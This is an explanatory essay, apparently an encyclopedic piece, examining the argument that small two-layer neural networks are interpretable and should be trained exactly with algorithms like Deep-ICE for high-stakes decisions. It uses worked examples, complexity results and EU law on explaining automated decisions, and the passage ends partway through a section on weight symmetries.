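# Interpretability of Small Two-Layer Neural Networks as a Reason to Train Them to a Proven Optimum

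## The argument and the terms it uses

A neural network turns a list of numbers into a prediction through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps. The best-known networks have many layers and billions of weights, and nobody can follow their computation by reading those weights. Some researchers hold that people can understand a much smaller network, with a single hidden layer of two or three units. They conclude that for high-stakes decisions, developers should train such a network with an algorithm that provably finds the best one of that size, because the usual training methods don't guarantee finding it.

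He, Miao and Little (2026) make this argument most directly in *Deep-ICE*, named after their training algorithm. Their case for the algorithm starts from the harm that mistakes can cause. A wrongly denied parole can keep a person in prison for years, a poor bail decision can free someone dangerous, and a faulty pollution model can rate polluted air as safe to breathe. They argue that models for such purposes should be both accurate and transparent, and that one effective way to achieve both is to "identify the best interpretable model within a given hypothesis set". A hypothesis set is the collection of models that training can choose from, such as all two-layer networks with three hidden units.

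Rudin (2019) used all three examples in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The pollution case dates from the 2018 California wildfires, when a proprietary model that Google relied on rated the air as good for outdoor activities while people were finding their cars covered in ash. He and Little (2023) drew on Rudin in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* to argue for exact training of linear classifiers, the simplest models in common use. They described the ideal model as "simple enough to be easily understood (interpretable), and optimally accurate (exact)". *Deep-ICE* extends that ideal from linear models to small neural networks.

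### Two-layer networks

A two-layer network, or shallow network, has one layer of hidden units and one output layer. In the training problem, N is the number of training examples, D is the number of input features, and K is the number of hidden units. In a parole model, the features might be a prisoner's age and number of past offences, and each training example would be a past case with a known outcome.

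Every hidden unit multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. For hidden unit k and an input x, this gives the weighted sum wₖ·x + bₖ. A ReLU unit (short for rectified linear unit) outputs that sum when it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The output layer multiplies the result from each unit by a further weight, αₖ, and adds everything together:

f(x) = Σₖ αₖ · max(0, wₖ·x + bₖ), for k = 1, …, K

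The sign of f(x) gives the predicted class. For example, an invented network with two features and two hidden units could be f(x) = 3·max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1) − max(0, x₂ − 2). For the input (4, 1), the weighted sums are 2 and −1, so only the first unit is on, and the score of 6 gives the positive class. For the input (1, 4), the sums are −4 and 2, so only the second unit is on, and the score of −2 gives the negative class.

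He and colleagues simplify the formula further. Because max(0, ab) equals a·max(0, b) whenever a is zero or more, they can move the size of each output weight inside its hidden unit, leaving only a plus or minus sign outside. In the invented network, 3·max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1) becomes max(0, 3x₁ − 3x₂ − 3). Any two-layer ReLU network is therefore a sum of K units, each of which adds to the score or subtracts from it.

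*Deep-ICE* also covers a second kind of network, built from maxout neurons. A rank-K maxout neuron computes K weighted sums and outputs the largest:

f(x) = maxₖ (wₖ·x + bₖ), for k = 1, …, K

K is the number of linear functions that the neuron compares. As a classifier, the neuron joins K linear tests with "or". It predicts the positive class if at least one of its weighted sums is positive, and the negative class only if all are negative. With K = 1, it is an ordinary linear classifier. A larger maxout network would take a weighted sum of several such neurons. In the experiments, K ranges only from one to three.

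He and colleagues justify using a two-layer network instead of a simpler linear model by arguing that two-layer networks can represent any continuous function, citing a 1957 theorem by the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. That theorem allows hidden units far more complicated than a ReLU. A network with two or three ReLU units can represent only functions made of a few linear pieces, which is more than a linear model can represent but far from every continuous function.

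### Training and the proven optimum

Training means choosing the weights. To compare one choice with another, developers need a loss function, which measures how badly a model fits an example; the training loss is the total over all N examples. For classification the most direct measure is the 0–1 loss, the number of training examples that the model gets wrong:

E = Σₙ 1[sign f(xₙ) ≠ tₙ], for n = 1, …, N

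In this formula, tₙ is the true class of example n, either +1 or −1, and the bracket contributes one for an error and zero for a correct prediction. Empirical risk minimisation is the search for the weights with the lowest training loss.

Most developers train networks by gradient descent, which starts from random weights, computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. This does not work on the 0–1 loss. He and Little explain that the slope of this loss is zero wherever it exists, because a tiny change in the weights usually alters no prediction and so leaves the number of errors unchanged. Developers therefore use a smooth loss that responds to small changes, such as the logistic loss, and assume that a low value of that loss will mean few errors.

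The substitute creates a gap between what the developer wants and what the procedure minimises. A network with a hidden layer adds a further difficulty, because gradient descent can settle in a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change improves, although a quite different set would do better. Boursier and Flammarion report in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that this happens regularly once the number of training examples passes a level they call the optimization threshold. Trained models then end in spurious local minima instead of the global minimum of the training loss. He and colleagues give the example of a rank-2 maxout neuron in which gradient descent placed one of the two linear functions outside the region of the data, where it had no effect on any prediction.

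Exact optimisation trains a model to the lowest possible training loss in its class and proves that no model in the class has a lower one. This is possible in principle because a boundary can divide a finite set of examples in only finitely many ways. Although the weights vary continuously, they therefore produce only finitely many distinct outcomes on the training data, and an algorithm can work through these. Deep-ICE does so by enumeration.

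"Optimal" here means optimal for a particular class of models, loss and dataset. A developer who raises K from two to three or adds a hundred new cases has a new problem with a new optimum. The proof also covers only the training examples. A parole board cares about prisoners whose outcomes are still unknown, and the model could make more or fewer errors on them.

### Interpretable models and explanations

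An inherently interpretable model is one whose designers restrict its form so that people can understand the computation itself. A list of three if–then rules is an example, because the rules are the model's entire computation and a person can follow them.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after the model is trained. It is often a simpler model that reproduces most of the original model's predictions but may use different features.

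Rudin offers no general definition of interpretability and regards it as specific to each domain, since what helps a doctor read a risk score may be useless to someone classifying images. In the footnote defending their description of two-layer networks as interpretable, He and colleagues repeat this point and give two reasons of their own. One is that "Shallow architecture enables direct inspection". The network's output is only a linear combination of the hidden units' outputs, so a reader can see what each unit contributes.

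The other reason is geometric. In their words, "each hidden neuron represents a hyperplane decision boundary in the input space". A hyperplane is the set of inputs at which a weighted sum equals zero. It is a line when there are two features and a plane when there are three. A ReLU unit is on for inputs on one side of its hyperplane and off for inputs on the other. The K hyperplanes divide the input space into regions, and within each region the network reduces to a single linear formula.

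The footnote makes the claim more careful than it was in the preprint of *Deep-ICE*, where He, Miao and Little (2025) wrote that two-layer networks "remain fully interpretable" and went straight on to the training problem. The published version drops "fully" and gives reasons.

### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument rests on five premises.

1. **Two-layer networks with few hidden units are interpretable.** The two reasons in *Deep-ICE* set no limit on the number of units and would apply equally to a network with ten thousand. The claim is most plausible for a handful of units, which is also the only size that the algorithm can handle.
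2. **Exact algorithms can train such networks at useful sizes.** The worst-case running time of Deep-ICE grows in proportion to N raised to the power DK + 1, so a great deal depends on how many features and hidden units a real decision needs.
3. **The proven optimum is worth having.** It has to offer something that a good approximate solution lacks, whether that is fewer errors on new cases or the certainty that no better model of the same form exists.
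4. **In high-stakes settings, an interpretable model is better than an opaque one with post-hoc explanations.** Without this premise a developer could train a large network and explain its decisions afterwards.
5. **No other interpretable model would serve better.** He and colleagues do not state this premise, but the conclusion needs it.

The conclusion is that developers of models for high-stakes decisions should train a small two-layer network to a proven optimum.

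Interpretability alone would not justify training a network to a proven optimum. A two-layer network trained by gradient descent has the same form as one trained by Deep-ICE, so a person can inspect its weights and draw its hyperplanes in the same way. A small K connects interpretability to optimal training because it keeps the network simple enough for a person to read and the number of candidate networks small enough to search exhaustively. High stakes justify the computation that this search requires.

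The fifth premise is needed because an exact algorithm finds the best model in a set chosen beforehand. A hospital could accept the other four premises and still decide to train an optimal rule list or an optimal linear classifier, and a proof that a network is optimal would not count against that decision.

### Who holds which premises

Premise 4 comes from Rudin, who holds that explanations of opaque models are often unreliable, whereas an inherently interpretable model provides an explanation that matches what it computes. *Sparse and Accurate Models Towards Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), a thesis from Duke University, where Rudin works, takes the same position.

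Rudin also defends exact or near-exact optimisation, but for other kinds of model. She wants to minimise the share of misclassified training examples plus a penalty, λ, for each additional element of the model. With λ at 0.01, a rule list gains another rule only if that rule cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. The CORELS algorithm solves this problem for rule lists. On criminal-justice data from Broward County, Florida, it found an optimal list of three rules in under a minute. A second algorithm, RiskSLIM, builds scoring systems like those doctors use, in which each fact about a patient adds or subtracts a small whole number of points.

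The two versions of the case for optimisation differ over model size, which matters for interpretability. In Rudin's problem, model size is part of what the algorithm minimises, so a better solution can be shorter and more readable. She warns that heuristic methods may use 200 logical conditions where five would be as accurate. In *Deep-ICE*, the developer fixes K in advance and the algorithm minimises only errors, so the optimum is more accurate on the training data than other networks of the same size, but no smaller.

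Rudin also does not propose two-layer ReLU networks as interpretable models. She considers deep networks black boxes, and the neural networks she recommends are specially designed to classify an image by comparing parts of it with typical parts of training images. The extension to ordinary two-layer networks, and with it premise 1, comes from He, Miao and Little.

Exact training of two-layer networks is part of a larger programme for He. A draft of his doctoral thesis, *Recursive optimization* (2024), has a section on why exact algorithms for simple, interpretable models deserve study. Following Rudin, he rejects the belief that accurate models must be opaque, and he gives a linear model as his example of an interpretable model that could aid scientific discovery. The finished thesis (He, 2025) applies one framework for designing exact algorithms to linear classification, decision trees,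 clustering and ReLU networks, so the programme also offers exact training for some of the two-layer network's closest rivals. He and Little give a reason to try a linear classifier first. They write that where a dataset is simple enough for a linear classifier to be sufficiently accurate, no other model can outperform the exact linear one.

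## What "interpretable" can mean for a small network

Calling a two-layer network with few hidden units interpretable can mean several things, and such a network fits some of these meanings much better than others. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers often called models interpretable without defining the word, and that they meant different things by it. He divided transparency into three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole of it, decomposable if each part has an intuitive meaning, and algorithmically transparent if people understand how its training algorithm behaves.

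### Working through the whole model

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, carry out every calculation that leads to the prediction. "Reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human cognition restrict the ambiguity to a few orders of magnitude. No family of models is always simulatable. A very deep decision tree or a linear model with a great many features can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

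This supports premise 1, although it depends on the network's total size rather than on its having one hidden layer. Once the output weights are inside the hidden units, a prediction takes K × D multiplications. The invented network with two features and two units needs four. A network with 20 features and five units needs 100, which would take someone with a calculator perhaps 15 minutes. With the same 20 features and 10,000 units, it needs 200,000.

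A balanced decision tree with 63 yes–no tests uses only six of them for any one case, so the reader can ignore the rest. A network with 20 features and three units also has 63 numbers on its input side, but the reader needs all of them for every prediction, because finding out whether a unit is on requires computing its weighted sum.

### Parts with a meaning of their own

Someone can do a model's 100 multiplications correctly without understanding why a loan application was refused. Decomposability comes closer to that understanding. Lipton describes it as each input, parameter and calculation having an intuitive explanation. A node in a decision tree might represent all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150, and a weight in a linear model might represent the strength of the association between a feature and the outcome. The features themselves also have to make sense to the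 reader.

A hidden unit passes this test when people have a name for what it computes. Suppose x₁ is monthly income and x₂ is monthly spending, both in thousands of euros. The unit max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1) then measures the amount by which a household's monthly surplus exceeds 1,000 euros. With 20 features, a unit adds up multiples of age, past offences, months in work and 17 other features, and people usually have no name for the result.

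The weights are also harder to read than those of a linear model. In the invented network, a small increase in x₂ changes the score by 0, −1, −3 or −4 times that amount, depending on which units are on, so no single number describes the effect of x₂. The weights of hidden units can also mislead in the way Lipton warns that linear weights can. In a linear model, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age or immunodeficiency.

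The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three properties as nested, so that a simulatable model must also be decomposable and algorithmically transparent. By this stricter definition, a network whose units have no describable meaning is not simulatable, however few units it has. Lipton's definitions allow for a model that a person can calculate by hand without being able to say what its parts mean, and many small networks are like this.

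### A training algorithm that people understand

Exact training makes the clearest difference to algorithmic transparency. Lipton's example is again the linear model, for which researchers understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on a dataset they have not yet seen. They have no such guarantee for deep learning. An exact algorithm provides most of this guarantee for a two-layer network, because on any dataset small enough for the algorithm to finish, it finds a network with the fewest possible training errors. The solution is not unique, however, since many different networks achieve this minimum and the algorithm returns one of them.

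The meaning of "algorithmic transparency" has changed since Lipton used it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps his three properties but applies the term to models whose calculation from input to output is open to scrutiny. Any network with published weights meets that definition, regardless of who trained it or how, so exact training adds nothing to this kind of transparency.

Exact training does not directly improve simulatability or decomposability either, because it does not change the form of the network. It could help indirectly if better training let a smaller model match the accuracy of a larger one. The experiments by He and colleagues contain some evidence of this. On five of their eleven datasets they solved the K = 1 case exactly, and each time the resulting model was more accurate on held-out cases than a rank-3 maxout neuron trained by gradient descent. On four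 of these datasets the difference was between about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, less than the standard deviation across the test folds. On the fifth it was 23 points, but that dataset has only 72 cases. A rank-1 maxout neuron is also just a linear classifier, so these results support replacing the small network with something simpler rather than training it exactly.

### Constraints on the form of the model

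He and colleagues quote Rudin in a footnote rather than relying on Lipton. Rudin writes that an interpretable model usually has a form constrained so that it is useful to someone or obeys structural knowledge of the domain. Rudin regards sparsity as a common measure of interpretability for structured data (tables of features such as age or income), because people can hold only about seven items in mind at once.

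A limit on the number of hidden units is a constraint on form, but it does little for sparsity when every unit uses every feature. Each unit has D weights and one constant, which makes K(D + 1) numbers on the input side of the network:

| Hidden units | 2 features | 9 features | 20 features | 27 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 20 | 42 | 56 |
| 3 | 9 | 30 | 63 | 84 |
| 5 | 15 | 50 | 105 | 140 |

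The datasets in *Deep-ICE* have between 2 and 27 features. Of the networks in the table, only the one with two features and two units has seven or fewer numbers. A defender of premise 1 could count each unit as one item, which would make five units easy to keep in mind. That count is fair if each unit has a short description, as with the household's spare income, but nobody can hold a sum of 20 unrelated terms in mind as a single item.

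Deep-ICE is unlikely to produce sparse units because it considers hyperplanes that pass through D of the training examples, and a weight is exactly zero only if the hyperplane runs parallel to that feature's axis. Before training, He and colleagues add a little random noise to the data to rule out coincidental alignments, so in practice every weight will differ from zero. Deep-ICE does not look for sparser networks that are also optimal, but a developer could set small weights to zero afterwards and recount the errors. If the count stayed the same, the sparser network would still be optimal, because the proof concerns only the number of errors.

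Having few units also does not build domain knowledge into a network. A parole board might require that the predicted risk never fall as the number of past offences rises. A two-layer network is certain to meet this requirement if every unit that adds to the risk score gives offences a weight of zero or more, and every unit that subtracts from it gives them a weight of zero or less. Developers could impose these limits on the weights during training, but *Deep-ICE* does not, and without them a small network can violate the requirement as easily as a large one. Experiments with the people who would use the network are needed to determine whether its form is useful to them.

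### Questions about a decision

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes a definition that does not depend on human judgement. It compares classes of models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their decisions. For a given question, one class is more interpretable than another if answering the question for the first class belongs to a strictly easier category of computational problem.

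They illustrate the questions with a journal that rejects papers automatically. An author might ask for the smallest change that would get the paper accepted. In the formal version, called minimum change required, all features are yes-or-no, and the question is whether changing at most k of them can reverse the decision. Or the editor might explain that the journal rejected the paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. Those two facts are a sufficient reason because, as long as they hold, no change to the other features can alter the decision. In minimum sufficient reason, the question is whether a sufficient reason with at most k features exists.

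Both questions are easy to answer for a linear model. Suppose a lender gives 4 points for a steady job, 2 for no missed payments and 1 for owning a home, subtracts 3, and approves any positive total. An applicant with a steady job, no missed payments and no home scores 3. Losing the job would lower the total to −1, so the minimum change is one feature. The job alone is also a sufficient reason, because 4 − 3 is positive even if both other answers are no. In general, a computer only has to rank the features by how much they contribute to the decision and try the top k.

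Barceló and colleagues obtained these results for three classes of models:

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a given sufficient reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
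| Count the inputs accepted when some features are fixed | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The decision diagrams generalise decision trees, and no path through them tests the same feature twice. Perceptrons are linear classifiers, and multilayer perceptrons are ReLU networks with any number of layers. Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but every known method of finding one can take exponential time. For a coNP-complete problem, the same is true of counterexamples. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are believed to be harder still, and #P-complete problems involve counting all the solutions.

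The table shows an interpretability advantage for linear models and decision diagrams over neural networks, but none for shallow networks over deep ones, because the hardness results already hold for a small, fixed number of layers. Barceló and colleagues found a difference using parameterised complexity, a finer theory that measures how a problem's difficulty depends on one small quantity, such as the number of features to change. They proved that for minimum change required, networks with 3t + 3 layers are more interpretable than networks with 9t + 27 layers, for every whole number t from 1 upwards. For example, when t = 1, networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36. The proof covers only networks whose weights have few digits, and it relies on the unproven assumption that each level in a certain hierarchy of complexity classes is strictly harder than the one below.

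Six layers is the smallest case of the theorem. A two-layer network can be padded to six layers with units that copy their input, so it shares the advantage over 36 layers. The theorem does not establish that two layers are better than six, or six better than ten.

Minimum change required is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. Barceló and colleagues show this by reduction from the vertex cover problem, which is to post guards at as few junctions as possible so that every street has a guard at one or both ends. A two-layer network can encode this problem with one yes–no feature per junction and one hidden unit per street. For a street between junctions u and v, the unit computes max(0, 1 − xᵤ − xᵥ), so it is on only if neither end has a guard. The network accepts an input only when all the units are off. If the input starts with no guards, the smallest change that leads to acceptance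 is therefore the smallest set of guards that covers every street. The network has only one hidden layer, but its number of hidden units grows with the number of streets.

### What few hidden units make easier

When features are continuous and K is small, a computer can answer several of these questions quickly. Each hidden unit is either on or off, so there are at most 2ᴷ activation patterns, and under any one pattern the network is a single linear formula. That makes it possible to use linear programming, a standard technique that finds the lowest or highest value of a linear formula under linear constraints in polynomial time. To find the smallest change that would reverse a decision, a computer can proceed as follows:

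1. Choose an activation pattern. This gives K linear constraints, since wₖ·z + bₖ must be at least zero for every unit that is on and at most zero for every unit that is off.
2. Replace the network with its formula for that pattern, which is the sum of αₖ(wₖ·z + bₖ) over the units that are on.
3. Among the inputs z that meet the constraints and fall on the other side of the decision, find the one closest to the person's actual data, measured by the total amount of change across all features.
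4. Repeat for the other patterns and keep the closest input overall.

In the invented network, the input (4, 1) has a score of 6. The four patterns give these results:

| Units on | Formula | Total change needed for a negative score |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 1 | just over 1.75 |
| First only | 3x₁ − 3x₂ − 3 | impossible |
| Second only | 2 − x₂ | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | impossible |

The smallest change is therefore to raise x₂ from 1 to just above 2.75 and leave x₁ unchanged. This answer is exact, and a reader can use it without interpreting any weights.

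Checking a sufficient reason works the same way. The computer fixes the features in question, lets the others vary within their allowed ranges, and finds the lowest score under each pattern. If all of these scores are positive, the reason is sufficient for a positive decision. Five units require at most 32 linear programs and ten units at most 1,024, but 30 units could require more than a billion. A rank-K maxout neuron needs fewer linear programs because it accepts an input if any of its K linear tests passes. One linear program can search the inputs it rejects, and K small ones can search those it accepts.

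Finding the smallest sufficient reason takes more work. The usual shortcut starts from all D features and drops each one that the decision doesn't depend on. With 20 features and five units, that means solving at most 640 linear programs. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that the result can depend heavily on the order in which features are dropped. No feature in the final set is redundant, but a different order might have led to a smaller set, and ruling that out can require checking very many combinations.

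The argument also relies on continuous features. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, proved that with yes–no features, explaining a combination of just two linear models is intractable, although explaining a combination of a few decision trees is not. A rank-2 maxout neuron shows why. One of its linear tests can accept when a weighted total is above a target, and the other when the total is below it. The neuron then rejects only inputs whose total equals the target, and finding such an input among yes–no features is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues add that their findings extend to real-valued inputs, but linear programming can still check a sufficient reason over continuous ranges quickly for any fixed number of linear models.

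This hardness matters little for the networks that exact training can handle. It describes how the worst case grows as features are added without limit. With 20 yes–no features, there are only about a million possible inputs, and a computer can try them all, even for a network with thousands of hidden units. A small K is therefore not much of an advantage in that setting.

A small K also matters little for some questions about the model as a whole. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) studied sets of features that are enough to preserve the model's decisions with a given average probability over a dataset. They proved that a computer can find such a set, with no redundant features, in polynomial time for any model that makes predictions quickly, including a large neural network. This works because knowing one more feature never lowers the average probability. But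 it can lower the probability for an individual decision, and finding such a set for an individual decision is NP-hard for neural networks.

Restricting which features a unit can combine may help more than restricting the number of units. Refaeli and colleagues consider neural additive models, which pass each feature through its own small network and add up the results. For these models, the number of checks needed to find the smallest sufficient reason grows only in proportion to the number of features. If the model also has components that combine features, the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even when each component combines at most a fixed number of features. Efficient algorithms are possible again if the combinations are sparse and overlap little. An ordinary two-layer network mixes all its features in every unit, so having few units makes each check fast but doesn't limit how many checks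 are necessary.

Barceló and colleagues do not claim their definition is the right one, and they acknowledge that most others refer to human understanding. Their approach also supports small networks for a different reason than *Deep-ICE* does. *Deep-ICE* argues that people can inspect the network directly, whereas in Barceló and colleagues' approach, people rely on a solver to answer their questions.

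### What the law requires

People who are refused credit may have more use for the solver's answer than for the weights, and European Union law supports this view. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision with legal or similarly significant effects rests solely on automated processing. The leading case on what this means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025.

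A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that heard the dispute, the information she received even suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by the court thought the company should disclose the mathematical formula, the values it had assigned to her and the intervals behind them.

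The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different view of what counts as an explanation. It ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", however complex the process, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Merely handing over "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" is not enough, and neither is a detailed account of every step, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result could be enough.

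The word "complex" in the judgment matters for small models because it leaves room to argue that a very short formula, such as a scoring system with five items, is an adequate explanation in itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), omits the word and rules out the mere communication of an algorithm in general, but it is not binding. A list of 105 weights and constants would almost certainly not be an adequate explanation. A step-by-step account of the arithmetic would also fail, so simulatability does not satisfy the ruling.

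A small network makes it easy for a lender to give the kind of answer the judges suggested, because a computer can calculate exactly the smallest change in the data that would have reversed the decision. A lender with a large network can also change the data, run the model again and report what happens, but it may not be able to prove that it has found the smallest change. The ruling does not require either lender to use an inherently interpretable model.

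## Reading a two-layer network

A loan officer could apply a small maxout classifier by hand from a card. The classifier joins K linear tests with "or", so the card needs only K rules, and those rules are the classifier's entire computation. This is the best evidence for premise 1. ReLU networks are harder to read, even with as few units.

### Maxout classifiers as lists of rules

Suppose a lender wants to flag risky applicants for a closer look. Let m be the number of payments an applicant missed in the past year, and d the debt ratio, meaning total debt divided by yearly income. An invented rank-2 maxout classifier flags the applicant if at least one of two rules holds:

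- Rule A: m − 3 ≥ 0
- Rule B: 10d + m − 6 ≥ 0

Rule A catches anyone with three or more missed payments. Rule B trades debt against missed payments, and one missed payment counts as much as debt worth a tenth of a year's income. Two applicants with the same debt ratio get different results:

| Applicant | Rule A | Rule B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.5, m = 0 | −3 | −1 | not flagged |
| d = 0.5, m = 2 | −1 | 1 | flagged by rule B |

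The lender can fully explain to the second applicant why she was flagged. Her debt of half a year's income and her two missed payments together exceed the limit in rule B, and rule A did not contribute. The lender can also tell her that a debt ratio just below 0.4 would have avoided the flag.

One rule is enough to explain why an applicant was flagged, but explaining why an applicant was not flagged takes all K rules, because every one must fail. To describe the applicants who pass, the lender therefore has to join the opposite conditions with "and": m is below 3, and 10d + m is below 6. He and colleagues use this asymmetry between flagging and passing in a proof about reversing the sign of every weight. The reversal changes the answer only for inputs on which all the rules agreed. The second applicant's sums, −1 and 1, become 1 and −1, so the reversed classifier flags her too.

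The applicants who pass also form a convex region. If two applicants pass, so does anyone whose figures lie on the straight line between theirs. This shape suits a risk that grows steadily with debt and missed payments. A single maxout neuron can't flag middle incomes while passing low and high ones, however many rules it has, unless the developer swaps the two classes.

The sizes of the sums are less informative than their signs. An applicant with d = 0.4 and m = 4 scores 1 on rule A and 2 on rule B, but the higher score doesn't make rule B the main reason for the flag. The lender could write rule A as 100m − 300 ≥ 0 without changing any decision, and the applicant would then score 100 on it. The lender should report every rule that holds, without ranking them.

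This works better with fewer features. With two, each rule fits in a sentence. With 20, the lender can still see which rule in the "or" held, but that rule is a sum of 20 terms. This reading also applies only to a single maxout neuron. In a larger maxout network, a neuron with a negative weight can outweigh a positive result from another neuron. ReLU networks have the same difficulty, because a ReLU unit is a rank-2 maxout neuron that compares one weighted sum with zero.

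### One formula for each linear region

Any single decision by a ReLU network can be explained exactly. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* that such a network is equivalent to a set of linear classifiers, each applying within one convex region of the input space. Their method, OpenBox, runs an input through the network, records which units are on, and computes the linear formula for that activation pattern and the inequalities that define where the formula holds.

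In the invented network from the earlier sections, f(x) = 3·max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1) − max(0, x₂ − 2), the formula at the input (4, 1) is 3x₁ − 3x₂ − 3. It holds when x₁ − x₂ is at least 1 and x₂ is at most 2. The formula explains the score, and the two inequalities explain why it applies. The same explanation holds for every input in that region.

The proof covers networks with any number of layers, and Chu and colleagues tested the result on networks with two and three hidden layers. But the regions are simpler in a two-layer network, which has only one hidden layer. Each hidden unit's boundary is a single hyperplane across the whole input space, whereas in a deeper network a second-layer unit's boundary can bend each time it enters a new region, because the unit depends on the first layer's output. Crossing a boundary in a two-layer network also makes the same change to the formula everywhere.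 In the invented network, turning on the second unit subtracts x₂ − 2 whether or not the first unit is on. Someone who knows the K units can therefore work out the formula for any region by addition.

People can draw a whole network as a line graph if it has only one input feature. In *Convex Geometry and Duality of Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Ergen and Pilanci (2020) proved that when a network has enough units to fit every training example, the perfect fit with the smallest weights joins the training points with straight lines and bends only at those points. A reader can take any score from such a graph but should not make too much of where it bends, because a bend at a monthly income of 2,340 euros may mean only that one customer in the data earned that much. The same caution applies to Deep-ICE, which places its hyperplanes through training examples.

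An exact formula can still be hard to understand. Chu and colleagues trained networks with eight units in the first hidden layer and two in the second on clothing photographs of 784 pixels each. They describe the weights in the formulas for telling coats from pullovers as cluttered. They then trained another network with constraints that favoured non-negative weights and set many weights to zero. Its formulas picked out the collar and breast of a coat and the shoulder of a pullover, and its test accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 86.8% without the constraints. They judged readability themselves by looking at the pictures and did not test other people. Both networks had exact formulas, so the improvement in readability came from the constraints. A lender whose formulas have 20 weights each may need similar constraints.

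### How many regions there are

K hyperplanes in a space with D features create at most this many regions:

R = Σᵢ C(K, i), for i = 0, …, min(D, K)

Here C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i hyperplanes out of K. With two features, the hyperplanes are lines, and adding them one at a time shows where the formula comes from. The first line cuts the plane into two regions. The second line crosses the first and splits both regions, which makes four. The third can cross both earlier lines and split three regions, which makes seven. Three units have eight possible activation patterns, but with two features at least one never occurs.

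| Hidden units | 2 features | 5 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 56 | 638 | 1,024 |

A network with K units and at least as many features has at most 2ᴷ formulas, and adding features does not raise that maximum. A credit classifier with 20 features and three units has at most eight formulas, which fit on one page. With ten units it could have 1,024, which is more than anyone is going to read.

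The data may produce far fewer patterns than the network allows. The networks that Chu and colleagues trained on photographs had ten hidden units in total, which allow 1,024 patterns. They found 78 in the network that distinguished ankle boots from bags and 23 in the one that distinguished coats from pullovers. Constraining the weights reduced the counts to 3 and 18. A lender could count the patterns among past applicants in the same way, but a new applicant may still fall into a region that none of them occupied.

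In the form that He and colleagues use, each unit either adds to the score or subtracts from it. If only adding units are on in a region, the score is positive throughout, and if only subtracting units are on, it is negative, so the reader knows the class without the formula. The reader has to compare the units' contributions only when both kinds are on. That happens in three of the eight on/off patterns with two adding units and one subtracting unit, and in 961 of the 1,024 patterns with five of each.

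### Why the active units do not settle the class

When units of both kinds are on, the class depends on the size of their weights. Two networks with a single input show this:

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 2)

g(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, 4x − 4)

Both have a unit that turns on at x = 0 and adds to the score, and a unit that turns on at x = 1 and subtracts from it. A diagram of the hyperplanes, with arrows for the side on which each unit is on and a plus or minus sign for each output, would be identical for the two networks. But their scores differ:

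| x | Units on in both networks | f(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | first | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | both | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | both | −1 | −5 |

The score of f turns negative above x = 2, and the score of g above x = 4/3, so the networks disagree about the class at x = 1.5. Neither point is a hinge of either network, so neither network's decision boundary is one of its hidden units' hyperplanes.

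This contradicts part of the geometric case for interpretability in *Deep-ICE*. *Deep-ICE* states that a choice of K hyperplanes and K plus or minus signs characterises both maxout and ReLU networks. This is true for a maxout neuron, because the hyperplanes and their directions determine which rules hold, and the rules determine the class, but f and g show that it is false for a ReLU network. A footnote also calls each hidden unit's hyperplane a "decision boundary", but the hyperplane marks where the unit turns on, and the network's decision may change elsewhere.

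A person reading a ReLU network's decision therefore has to compare amounts. In a credit network, one unit might measure spare income and another might measure debt above some limit. If the loan officer knows only that both units are on, she knows that the applicant has some spare income and some excess debt, but not which outweighs the other. The arithmetic is easy with a few units and a few features, but it is a different task from checking which rule on a list applies.

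### What the weights leave undetermined

Different lists of weights can define the same function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the formulas for two kinds of weight change that don't affect a ReLU network's output. One is reordering the hidden units. Three hidden units can be ordered in six ways, so "the first unit" identifies a particular unit only if everyone uses the same copy of the network.

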